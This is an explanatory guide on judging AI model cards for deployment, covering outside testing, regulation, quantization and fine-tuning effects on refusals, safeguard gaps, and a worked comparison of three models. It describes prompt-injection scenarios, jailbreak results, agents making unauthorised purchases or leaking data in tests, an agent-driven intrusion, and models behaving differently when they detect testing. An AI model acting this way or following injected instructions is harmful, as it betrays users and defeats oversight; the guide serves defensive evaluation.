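A tester's access determines what it can find out. Someone with an ordinary account can measure how often a model refuses. To measure capability, a tester needs a version without safeguards, and only the developer can supply that for a closed model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* found that most companies reported tests with safeguards or without them, but not both. It recommends giving government agencies access to models before safeguards are added, so that the agencies can run their own evaluations.

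Access before release usually comes with conditions. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 mentions that METR could read the model's reasoning, which the public can't do in full, but also that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. OpenAI let METR publish, and this kind of review can have a proper purpose, such as removing trade secrets or attack instructions. But it brings back the problem of selection, because a buyer sees only the reports that a developer approved and can't know whether there were others.

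OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to validate the company's claims and protect against blind spots. The strongest sign that an assessment does this is an unflattering result that the tester publishes itself, such as SecureBio's report that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts.

At the other extreme, a developer may mention outside testing without saying anything useful about it. *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, covers the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part. The first version of the card didn't mention outside testing, and an update on April 28 referred to "third party external testers" without identifying them. A statement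 like that is level 1 on the evidence scale, because outsiders may have tested the model but readers don't learn what they found.

Google devotes more space to independent testing in its newer documents. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for independent testing of weapons risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. It has no such heading among its assessments of loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

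Competitors can also test each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's public models, which OpenAI says was meant to "surface gaps that might otherwise be missed". A competitor has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, but it also has reason to be tactful when the other company is testing its models in return.

Government testing of this kind depends on politics as well as the developers. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google put Argon through the American government's voluntary process for access before release. Days earlier, Google had joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia in signing a White House accord, promising stronger controls and monitoring. In *AI #188*, thezvi describes the accord as "morally binding" and says it also called for embedded evaluators, who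 are testers working inside the companies. A headline in the same issue says the White House was cutting off Britain's institute. A buyer can't assume the institute that tested one model will get access to the next.

When a card refers to outside testing, the housing charity should look for the tester's own report. If there is one, the charity should note which version of the model the testers had, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the developer could veto publication. If there isn't one, the charity has only the developer's account of what the tester found.

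### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring a model card. It applies to *frontier developers*, which it defines as those that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. The report must cover basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A model card or system card can serve as the report if it includes the required information.

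Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Their report on each model must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger the public, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. If SB 53 had been in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model was large enough to qualify, Google couldn't lawfully have released it weeks before the card.

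SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time doesn't count as a violation, so a developer is unlikely to be penalized for a careful test that turns out to be wrong. A million dollars is a small sum for companies of this size. The lawsuit itself is more likely to deter them, because the state could ask for the internal results behind a published claim.

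New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Act also prohibits false or misleading statements. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

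In *AI #170*, thezvi describes Illinois's SB 315 as a variation on the California and New York laws that adds a requirement for third-party audits. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor inside the company could see whether a developer left out unfavourable tests, which no reader of a card can do. Until the audits begin, a reference to compliance with state law isn't evidence that an outsider has checked anything.

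The European Union requires more documentation, but most of it isn't public. Article 53 of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators on request. Businesses that build the model into their own products must be told about its capabilities and limitations, technical requirements and acceptable uses, but the law doesn't specifically require providers to give them safety test results. Some free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to inform regulators and businesses unless they pose a systemic risk.

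Providers of the most powerful models have to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and reduce any systemic risks. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Under its safety chapter, signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each such model and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. They have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

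Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to an official request. The maximum for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, much more than the American states can impose. But the penalty for misleading information covers a misleading sentence in a public card only if the company repeats it to the Commission.

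The three American state laws make a developer's statements about weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control more credible than they were in 2024. They help the housing charity much less, since its main concerns are bad advice, leaked records and distressed tenants. A false claim about how well a model handles Polish or resists prompt injection could still break ordinary laws on misleading advertising, but none of the three laws requires a developer to publish such results. The charity is also outside the EU, so it probably couldn't demand the documentation that European businesses receive, though it could ask whether the developer offers it to everyone.

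### Proposals for a standard report

Several groups have proposed a common format, which would make omissions easier to spot. Mamirov and colleagues suggest 20 to 30 core fields for every important model's documentation, including the exact names of benchmarks and the known areas of risk. They want developers to publish these fields in a form software can read, so that a regulator or buyer could compare hundreds of models at once.

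Reuel and colleagues focus on individual test results. They based their format, Evaluation Cards, on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who produce or use evaluations. Each score comes with a path that identifies exactly what it measures. For a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, for instance, the path would specify the version of that mathematics test, the part of it and the scoring rule. The card also records who reported the result, what settings they used, and whether other organisations got a similar figure.

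Their software fills in what it can from existing sources, because earlier forms that relied on developers to complete them were never widely adopted. It can't recover information that nobody published, and for a typical benchmark the available documentation covered only 10.7% of the fields. Where a developer and an outsider both reported the same result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the details needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none.

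A standard format wouldn't stop a developer from choosing an easy test, but readers would notice an empty field more easily than a missing paragraph in a 200-page card. Buyers can get some of this benefit now by sending the same questions to every developer on their shortlist. The charity could ask for just the number of prompts, the safeguards in place, the comparison model, the margin of error and the name of any outside tester.

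## From the tested model to the deployed service

Inferring a service's refusal rate from that of the model it is built on depends on five premises, and a model card can support only some of them. A buyer who reads that a model refused 97% of harmful requests is likely to make this inference and expect the service to refuse about 97% too.

| Premise | One way it can fail |
|---|---|
| The developer tested the model that the buyer will get | The developer tested an older model and assumed the new one was similar |
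| The test settings match the buyer's | The buyer runs a compressed copy |
| The buyer's service has the same safeguards | The developer's app has protections that the API lacks |
| Real attackers are no better than the testers | An attacker knows things about the victim that no tester knew |
| Nothing has changed since the test | The developer updates the model or its filters |

The card's results carry over to the service only if all five premises hold. If the housing charity is 90% sure of each premise, and the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If one fails, the service may be safer or less safe than the card suggests, and the charity has to work out which.

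### Verdicts inherited from another model

In its card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind judges that the model is unlikely to reach any of the dangerous capability levels in its safety framework. The company bases this on tests of the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. It says the older results should still apply because its assessments found no meaningful new capabilities in the areas the framework covers.

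Google DeepMind reports in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card that the model reached the *alert threshold*, an early warning below the critical level, for both CBRN and cybersecurity. In the CBRN tests, some experts got accurate, usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios. The company still placed the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and some details emerged only when an expert steered the conversation. The card for 3.8 Flash mentions neither alert, so a buyer has to open the older card to learn how close 3.7 Flash came to the critical level.

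These alerts make the inherited verdict less secure, because a model close to a threshold needs only a small improvement to cross it. Google DeepMind describes 3.8 Flash as better at software engineering, a skill that also helps with hacking. Gemini 3.6 Flash, an earlier model in the series, inherited its verdict from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google DeepMind ran additional cybersecurity tests on 3.6 Flash because previous models had reached the alert threshold. It doesn't mention any such tests for 3.8 Flash. The verdict for 3.8 Flash is probably right, since the two models came out about a month apart, but it is weaker evidence than a direct test.

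Anthropic also carries verdicts over from one model to another. It places Claude Sonnet 5.5 below its higher danger thresholds because Claude Opus 5.5 is below them and Sonnet did worse on most tests. This inference is safer than Google DeepMind's because it goes from a stronger model to a weaker one, but it can still fail for a particular skill. Claude Haiku 5.5 did better than the generally stronger Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use those predictions.

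Ordinary safety behaviour can change noticeably from one model version to the next. On Google DeepMind's multilingual safety test, 3.6 Flash scored 5.45 points better than 3.5 Flash, a gain about as large as the later loss in 3.8 Flash. The charity shouldn't rely on an older model's results for its Polish-speaking tenants.

The charity should also check which model it is using. Google DeepMind's API documentation for 3.7 Flash gives the exact version name, the month of the latest update and the available levels of "thinking" effort. The charity can record these details and compare them with the card.

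### Compressed copies

Meta tested Llama 4 with each parameter stored in 16 bits, in a format called bf16. At that precision, the 109 billion parameters of Llama 4 Scout take up about 218 gigabytes and would need three of NVIDIA's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. At 4 bits per parameter, they take up about 55 gigabytes and fit on one. This compression, called *quantization*, saves a buyer a lot of money.

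Meta provides code for compressing Scout to 4 bits and offers an 8-bit version of the larger Llama 4 Maverick. In the card, which NVIDIA reprints, Meta says that the 8-bit version maintains quality and that the 4-bit code minimises any loss of performance. The card gives no safety results for either.

A compressed copy of a model can keep the original's quality and still be less safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed copies of six small models with the originals. In nine of them, answer quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies in two popular 4-bit formats. Milder compression changed refusal rates by less than 3 points.

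If the charity's staff tried one of those nine copies, they would probably find its answers as good as the original's and have no reason to suspect a problem. They would have to test refusals separately.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied three small models and found significant changes in two, in opposite directions. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B was more likely than the original to continue a harmful reply once it had started one. A different 4-bit format changed neither model's behaviour.

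Kadadekar also tested Llama 3.2 3B and found that two 4-bit copies refused harmful requests at rates 21 to 23 percentage points lower than the original. Kaya used different prompts and a different way of compressing the model, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But a buyer can't tell from "4-bit" on a download page even whether a copy will refuse more or less than the original, so each copy needs to be compared with the original separately.

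These studies covered models with up to about 7 billion parameters, so the effect on Llama 4 Scout could differ in size or direction. A buyer can check by running the same harmful requests through both versions. A dozen requests would probably reveal a drop in refusals from 90% to 22%, but reliably detecting a drop from 90% to 78% would take about 140. The buyer should compare overall rates rather than individual answers, because Kaya found that the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts even for 8-bit copies, whose overall rates barely moved.

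### Further training

Suppose a contractor offers the charity a version of Llama with further training on housing law. The training material contains nothing harmful, so the charity might assume that the original safety results still apply.

*SafeTune* (2026) gives a good reason to doubt this. The researchers trained four small models further on harmless material, producing 16 new versions, and 15 of them refused fewer harmful requests than the original models did. The size of the change depended on the model and the subject. Training on mathematics lowered average refusal rates by at most 5.6 percentage points. Training on legal material lowered them by 28.4 points in one Llama model and 35.9 in another. The largest drop, from 78.1% to 13.6%, was in a Llama model trained on programming.

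Refusal rates also depend heavily on the choice of test. One medical version in *SafeTune* refused 79.5% of harmful requests on one benchmark and 22.1% on another, so a contractor could truthfully advertise either number.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, which measured how often models gave harmful answers before and after further training. Two models with 8 billion parameters ended about as safe as they started, one with 4 billion became safer, and only the smallest became less safe. Safety usually declined early in training and recovered later, so the shorter training in *SafeTune* may partly explain the difference in results. The researchers also found that an automated grader often marked meaningless answers as unsafe, so some apparent losses of safety may be grading errors.

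Models that other organisations have trained and published vary just as widely. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that one medical version of Llama gave unsafe answers 59.6 percentage points more often than the model it came from, while another gave them 35.8 points less often than its own. The paper attributes the improvement to safety examples in the second model's training data. But that model started from a base version of Llama that gave unsafe answers 59.7% of the time, so it had more room to improve.

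Further training can make larger models less safe too. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, further medical training lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 6.40 to 4.85.

The charity should ask the contractor for safety results from the finished version, along with the original model's results on the same tests. The charity may not need further training, because an assistant that looks up housing law in a set of approved documents can use new information without any change to the model's parameters.

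### When the safeguards differ

OpenAI ran the main safety and jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra without the filters it uses in production. The complete service should therefore be safer than the tested model, but it may also refuse more requests unnecessarily.

A buyer who runs an open-weight model without filters doesn't get this extra protection, so a test of the model alone is the right evidence for that buyer.

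Instructions can matter as much as filters. OpenAI tested several models on office tasks where they could make unauthorised purchases or disclose private data. It ran the tests with and without a *confirmation policy*, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user for approval. Users get this policy by default.

| Share of tests with an unwanted outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
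|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all types | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all types | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy made a large difference to Sol and a small one to Astra. A buyer who builds an assistant on Sol and leaves out such instructions could lose most of the protection against unauthorised purchases. OpenAI's own products include a standard instruction to discourage deception, but OpenAI left it out when testing for deception, so API customers should check whether they need to write their own.

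The difference between app and API results varies by model, so a buyer can't apply a standard correction. On Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% through the API and 95.7% in the app, a gap of 9.5 points. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports 97.9% and 99.0%, a gap of 1.1 points. Claude Fable 5's child safety results improved only with the app's system prompt.

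Safeguards may also differ if the charity uses Astra through a cloud host. OpenAI lists Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock alongside its own API. Before using either, the charity should ask the host which of OpenAI's filters and monitors apply there and who responds to an alert.

### A dispute over voting answers

In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven chatbots answered voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, as were about one in three of Claude's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted them could have registered too late.

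An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active because the nonprofit did part of its research through the API. The nonprofit replied that it had separately tested Claude through both the API and the web interface and found the answers comparable.

Both statements could be true. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, list two of Claude's election safeguards: a web search for current information and a banner that directs users to TurboVote, a voting guide from the nonprofit Democracy Works. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, writes that the banner appears in addition to the model's answer. Its absence from the API wouldn't change the answer's text, although users would lose a useful warning. A missing web search probably would change the text, and the nonprofit's comparison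 should have detected that.

The reply is therefore a good answer to whether Claude was less accurate through the API, but a weaker one to whether app users were equally likely to be misled, because some of them may have seen the banner. NPR gives no figures from the comparison, so outsiders can't judge how close the results were.

In 2024, Meta dismissed an election study as "meaningless" because it had tested a developer model instead of Meta's public products, according to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*. Google also pointed out that the researchers hadn't used its Gemini app. These objections are fair if the question is how well the apps work. But a buyer building on an API needs to know how well the model works without the app's protections, so such a study may be more useful to that buyer than the developers suggest.

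Anthropic's own election test wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it measured whether the model would help someone mislead voters, not whether the model answered voters' questions correctly. The charity has the same problem with deadlines, because a model could refuse every request for help with housing fraud and still give a tenant the wrong date for challenging an eviction.

### Attackers who know more than the testers

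Safety scores can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because attackers keep improving. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan's automated attacker, trained against earlier Claude models, succeeded in 58% of its attempts on coding tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 but almost never with Haiku 5.5. An attacker trained against Haiku 5.5 itself might succeed more often.

Real attackers may also have more time than testers, and more attempts make at least one success more likely. UNIAN's *Розробники чат-бота Claude заявили про першу у світі кібератаку за допомогою ШІ* describes Anthropic's report that a state-sponsored Chinese group misused Claude in an operation against about 30 organisations. The charity is unlikely to face an attacker with those resources.

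The charity's assistant may instead face someone who knows a tenant personally. An abusive former partner, for example, might use her date of birth, old address and children's names to persuade the assistant to reveal where she lives now. This takes no technical skill, and a general jailbreak test wouldn't cover it, so the charity's staff should test for it themselves with invented records.

Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently in real use, which makes a card's results even weaker evidence of how the deployed service will behave.

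### What changed after Astra's launch

OpenAI published the Astra system card on September 3, 2026, and changed it several times that month:

- On September 9, it clarified how its alignment tests related to the model's training and added a warning that a test without failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. It also removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers.
- On September 22, it corrected Astra's health scores. It also added an appendix on the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with new results for Astra on updated versions of some alignment tests.
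- On September 29, it added an appendix on Dots, always-on agents that use Astra.

The change log makes these revisions easy to follow, and they suggest that the developer maintains its documents. But a buyer who saved the card on launch day would have incorrect health scores and no information about Dots. The last addition also shows that a service can change while its model stays the same. An agent that works continuously has more opportunities to make a mistake than a chatbot that runs only when someone asks it a question.

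OpenAI may also update a model after launch, so a customer who starts using GPT-5.6 Sol today may get a different version from the one described in its original card.

Some changes to a deployed service come without a new model card. States United's *AI and Elections* studied how AI products answered voters' questions. Partway through the study, on or around February 2, 2026, Google's AI search began replacing written summaries with lists of links, especially for questions about elections. This may have reduced the number of wrong answers, but the January results no longer matched what users saw in February.

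Buyers also make changes themselves. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* warns that a system's risks change when, for example, a company adds web browsing or other tools to it, even though the model card may still be accurate.

Along with the dated copy of its system prompt, the charity should keep a record of the model version, the tools and the host. It should repeat its own tests every month or two even if nothing in the record has changed, because it may not hear about changes that the developer or host makes.

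### Security outside the model

Even if all five premises hold, the card's results cover only how the model behaves. In October 2026, a startup called Cathedral broke into Anthropic's business systems without having to get past Claude's safeguards. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for several days without success, then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software.

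The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and Slack messages. They also reached contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic said the agents didn't get its source code or model weights. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, citing The Washington Post, adds that the agents didn't reach users' prompts or Claude's answers.

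Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. Cathedral had submitted its findings through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws. But TechRadar reports that Anthropic accused the startup of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

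A model with better scores for refusals or prompt injection wouldn't have prevented the intrusion, because the weakness was in ordinary business software. The stolen contact details could still harm a customer such as the charity, because a criminal who knew which member of staff managed the account could send a convincing fake invoice.

To learn about this kind of security, a buyer has to read other documents.

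| Area | What the charity needs to know | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Who can read tenants' conversations, and which records the assistant can open | The supplier's security documents and the charity's own access policy |
| Data retention | How long the supplier keeps conversations, and whether the charity can shorten that | The data processing agreement and the service terms |
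| Logging | Whether staff can find out what the assistant did, when and for whom | The product documentation and the charity's own logging plan |
| Host's infrastructure | Whether an outsider has checked the host's security | An independent audit report, such as SOC 2, or an ISO 27001 certificate |
| Incident response | How quickly the supplier must report a breach, and who acts on it | The contract and the charity's own incident plan |

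*Access control* limits the damage when a model misbehaves. If the assistant can search all 5,000 tenants' records, one successful prompt injection could expose all of them. If it can open only the logged-in tenant's record, the same attack exposes only that record. The charity can set this limit in its own software, and it will work whether or not the model follows its instructions.

*Data retention* rules can differ between products from the same company. Google DeepMind lists separate terms for using Gemini 3.8 Flash through the Gemini API and through Google's enterprise platform. OpenAI published a page in August 2026 about offering "zero data retention" for its most capable models. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to online documents, found that OpenAI had removed a link to this page from its GPT-5.5 system card by September 4. The charity should save a dated copy of any terms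 it relies on.

Logs help staff investigate complaints, but they may contain names, addresses and details of rent arrears. The charity has to decide who can read them and when to delete them. Deleting them early protects tenants' privacy but makes it harder to find out what happened if someone discovers a problem months later.

An audit report is better evidence about the host's infrastructure than a developer's promise to take security seriously. However, the auditor may have examined the computers that run the model but not the sales or personnel software, which is the kind Cathedral exploited. The charity should check which systems and dates the report covers.

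For *incident response*, the contract should set a deadline for the supplier to tell the charity about a breach. UK law normally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator after it learns of a serious personal data breach. Tenants may be at risk before then, so a promise to notify customers "promptly" isn't enough. The charity should also decide who can switch off the assistant at a weekend, and how tenants will get urgent help while it is unavailable.

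## A worked choice between three models

Suppose a small software company in England (the supplier) wants to sell schools a homework assistant for pupils aged 13 to 17. Pupils would type in questions, and the assistant would answer using a searchable set of approved course documents. The supplier expects 5,000 pupils to use it and has shortlisted Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

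The supplier can work through the choice in six steps:

1. Check that each model is still on offer and that its terms allow the planned use.
2. Rank the risks of the service before opening any card.
3. Write down what each developer reports on each risk, with the evidence level and the test settings.
4. Turn every gap into a question, a contract term or a test.
5. Test the complete service.
6. Make the decision, and record what would reopen it.

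The supplier reads the terms first because this takes an hour and can rule a model out. It ranks the risks before reading the cards so that it doesn't give the most weight to whatever the developers measured best.

### Availability and terms

All three models are recent, and no developer appears to have withdrawn its model by early December 2026. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, and Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 on October 7, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4, so the supplier should confirm that it can download them, and check all three models again on the day it signs a contract.

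Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers from using the API in any service aimed at under-18s or "likely to be accessed by" them. A homework assistant for teenagers is such a service, so the supplier can't build it on the Gemini API.

Google also sells the model through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which has separate terms. In the forum thread *Question Regarding Age Restrictions for the Gemini API*, masachika asked whether the age rule also covers Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, and a reply said it does. A forum reply is weak evidence about a contract, so the supplier should get a written answer from Google.

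Anthropic allows products for minors, with conditions. *Updating our Usage Policy*, which announced this policy change, gave tutoring and test preparation as examples of useful services. Anthropic expects organisations that serve minors to add their own safeguards, such as age checks, content filters and monitoring. These organisations must also tell users they are talking to an AI system and comply with child safety and privacy laws. Anthropic audits them periodically and may suspend an account that keeps breaking its rules.

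Neither company's terms are evidence of how its model behaves with a 14-year-old. Google's terms bar such use, yet Google reports that the model passed the company's child safety thresholds. Anthropic's terms permit it, although *Child safety guidance for developers* confirms that Anthropic restricts its own consumer apps to adults.

The best available guide to Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence is the one for the previous version, Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that companies selling the model as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot once they earn more than $20 million a year, but that customer-facing chatbots don't count as such a service. The supplier would probably be free to use K3, but should check whether K3.1 Pro has the same licence.

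Running Kimi is harder than licensing it. K3's files take up 1.5 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would require 19 of NVIDIA's 80-gigabyte chips. A small company would almost certainly use a cloud host, whose own terms might exclude minors.

The housing charity should read these terms too. Some 16- and 17-year-olds would probably use its assistant, so Google's age rule may apply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review advice about an individual's legal rights before the individual receives it. This requirement covers an assistant that advises a tenant on how to fight her own eviction, but not one that explains in general how evictions work.

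### Ranking the risks

*Child safety and self-harm* come first because a bad reply on either could do serious and permanent harm. Among 5,000 teenagers, some will be self-harming, starving themselves or afraid of an adult, and a few will mention it to a homework assistant because they already have it open.

*Prompt injection* and *outdated answers* come next. Both are likely, but the supplier can limit the damage. A pupil might hide an instruction in white text on a shared worksheet so that the assistant insults everyone who uploads it. If the assistant can't send messages or open pupils' records, this is only a nuisance. Outdated answers hardly affect algebra, but a pupil could spend weeks revising a set text that the exam board has dropped.

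*CBRNE and cyber misuse* rank lower. A 15-year-old who asks how to make a nerve agent is very unlikely to succeed with any of these models. But pupils will ask how to make a smoke bomb or get into a classmate's account, and the assistant needs to refuse those requests while still explaining combustion and passwords.

Needless refusals also belong on the list. Pupils study genocide, drugs, reproduction and radioactive decay, so an assistant that avoids these subjects would be of little use to them.

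### The comparison table

The Haiku entries come from Anthropic's summary and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), which reports on the full system card. The Gemini entries come from Google DeepMind's card, and the Kimi entries come from Moonshot's launch announcement. "Match" refers to whether the developer's settings resemble those of the planned service. That service would run through an API or a host, use the supplier's own system prompt, and handle only text. Matching settings and safeguards are two of the five premises needed to infer anything about a service from a card.

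| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.71% safe replies to harmful requests of all kinds. Level 3. No match: used claude.ai's system prompt | Passed unpublished thresholds. Level 2. Match unclear | None found. Level 0 |
| Self-harm and eating disorders | Weaknesses remain in sensitive conversations. Level 2. Match unclear | No separate result. Level 0 | None found. Level 0 |
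| Prompt injection | 4.0% chance of success within 15 attempts when using tools. Level 3. Close match | No result. Level 0 | None found. Level 0 |
| Outdated answers | No cutoff in the summary. Level 0 | March 2026, but January 2025 in some subjects. Level 3. Match, though subjects not named | None found. Level 0 |
| Needless refusals | 0.82% of harmless requests. Level 3. No match: used claude.ai's system prompt | 1.1 points more than Gemini 3.7 Flash, no rate given. Level 3. Match unclear | None found. Level 0 |
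| CBRNE | Treated as reaching CB-1, with filters. Level 2. Probable match | Unlikely to reach any critical level. Level 2. No match: inferred from 3.7 Flash | None found. Level 0 |
| Cyber misuse | Refused 84.3% of malicious requests. Level 3. No match: worked as a coding agent | Same verdict as for CBRNE | Solved 81% of hacking tasks. Level 3. Partial match: measures skill, not refusals |

The supplier should start with the top two rows, rather than pick the model with the highest total level. In those rows, no model has a level 3 result from matching settings. None of these developers has published enough to show that its model is safe for this service.

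Haiku's 99.71% is the most impressive figure in the table but also the easiest to misread, because it combines child safety with weapons, extremism, surveillance, mental health and elections. If a tenth of the requests concerned self-harm and accounted for all the failures, the failure rate on self-harm would be 2.9%, ten times the overall rate. The supplier should check the full card for separate scores.

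The system prompt may also have helped. Help Net Security reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about weapons when Anthropic tested it through the API without a system prompt. Anthropic advises API developers to add their own safeguards.

Kimi's only figure concerns one of the lowest-ranked risks. "None found" doesn't prove that Moonshot ran no other tests, so the supplier should read the documents that come with the download and ask the company. NVIDIA notes that the card for the previous version, K3, doesn't name its pretraining datasets, which isn't encouraging on disclosure.

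Outside tests of K3 may help a little. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the model hosted by Moonshot with a filter and reasoning on, and hosted by a third party with neither. The supplier would face these kinds of differences when choosing a host, but because the filter and reasoning changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Questions, contract terms and tests

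| Gap | What the supplier does |
|---|---|
| Google's cloud terms may exclude minors | **Question:** Do the terms of the Enterprise Agent Platform allow a service for pupils aged 13 to 17? |
| No separate child safety or self-harm score | **Question:** What did the model score on each through the API, with what system prompt, and in how many conversations? |
| Kimi's safeguards depend on the host | **Question:** Which filters do you run, and have you compressed the model? |
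| The model or its filters may change | **Contract term:** 30 days' notice, with the old version available until then |
| Staff may have to investigate a complaint | **Contract term:** access to logs for an agreed period, then deletion |
| Another customer may discover a failure first | **Contract term:** a report within 24 hours of any incident affecting child safety or pupils' data |
| Weak or missing evidence on pupils in distress | **Test:** 600 simulated conversations |
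| Hidden instructions in worksheets | **Test:** 50 doctored documents, each tried 15 times |
| Unknown or uneven cutoff | **Test:** 20 questions about this year's exam specifications |

The notice period has to be long enough to repeat the tests. Google DeepMind published the cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash about a month apart, so a service that always used the newest version could change models twice in a school term.

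The doctored documents should each get 15 tries because a bored class can easily make that many attempts in one lesson. The supplier can fix most outdated answers by adding the current exam specifications to the approved documents, then rerunning the 20 questions to check that the assistant uses them.

A small supplier probably can't persuade a large developer to change its standard contract. A cloud host or reseller may be more willing to negotiate. If not, the supplier can cover some of the gaps by keeping its own logs, choosing a fixed model version where the developer offers one, and running 30 test conversations every night to catch large changes. It can't replace the incident reports, because only the developer knows what has happened to other customers.

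The supplier also needs a plan for losing access to the model. Teenagers will test the limits of any chatbot, and Anthropic may suspend customers with a persistently high rate of violations. The supplier should be able to block one pupil's account without blocking the others, and know what pupils will see if the model becomes unavailable the night before an exam.

### How many conversations to test

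The supplier wants to be 95% confident that the assistant mishandles no more than 0.5% of conversations with pupils in distress. By the 3/*n* rule, it needs 600 test conversations without a failure (3/0.005). Staff must test the finished service, with its own system prompt and filters, because testing the model alone would repeat the mismatch in the table.

A model that never fails in testing could still harm pupils. Suppose the 5,000 pupils each have two conversations a week for 39 weeks, or 390,000 in a school year, and one in 100 of these involves a pupil in distress. A failure rate of 0.5% in those 3,900 conversations would mean about 20 bad replies a year. To bring the bound down to two a year, the supplier would need about 6,000 test conversations without a failure. It would do better to spend some of that effort on a second safeguard, such as a separate filter that alerts school staff.

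A good assistant can also fail this test. One with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has only a 55% chance of getting through 600 conversations without a failure (0.999⁶⁰⁰). The supplier could instead run about 950 conversations and allow one failure, which gives the same bound and raises the chance of passing to about 75%. It has to choose between the two designs before it starts, because adding conversations after a failure would make the bound too optimistic.

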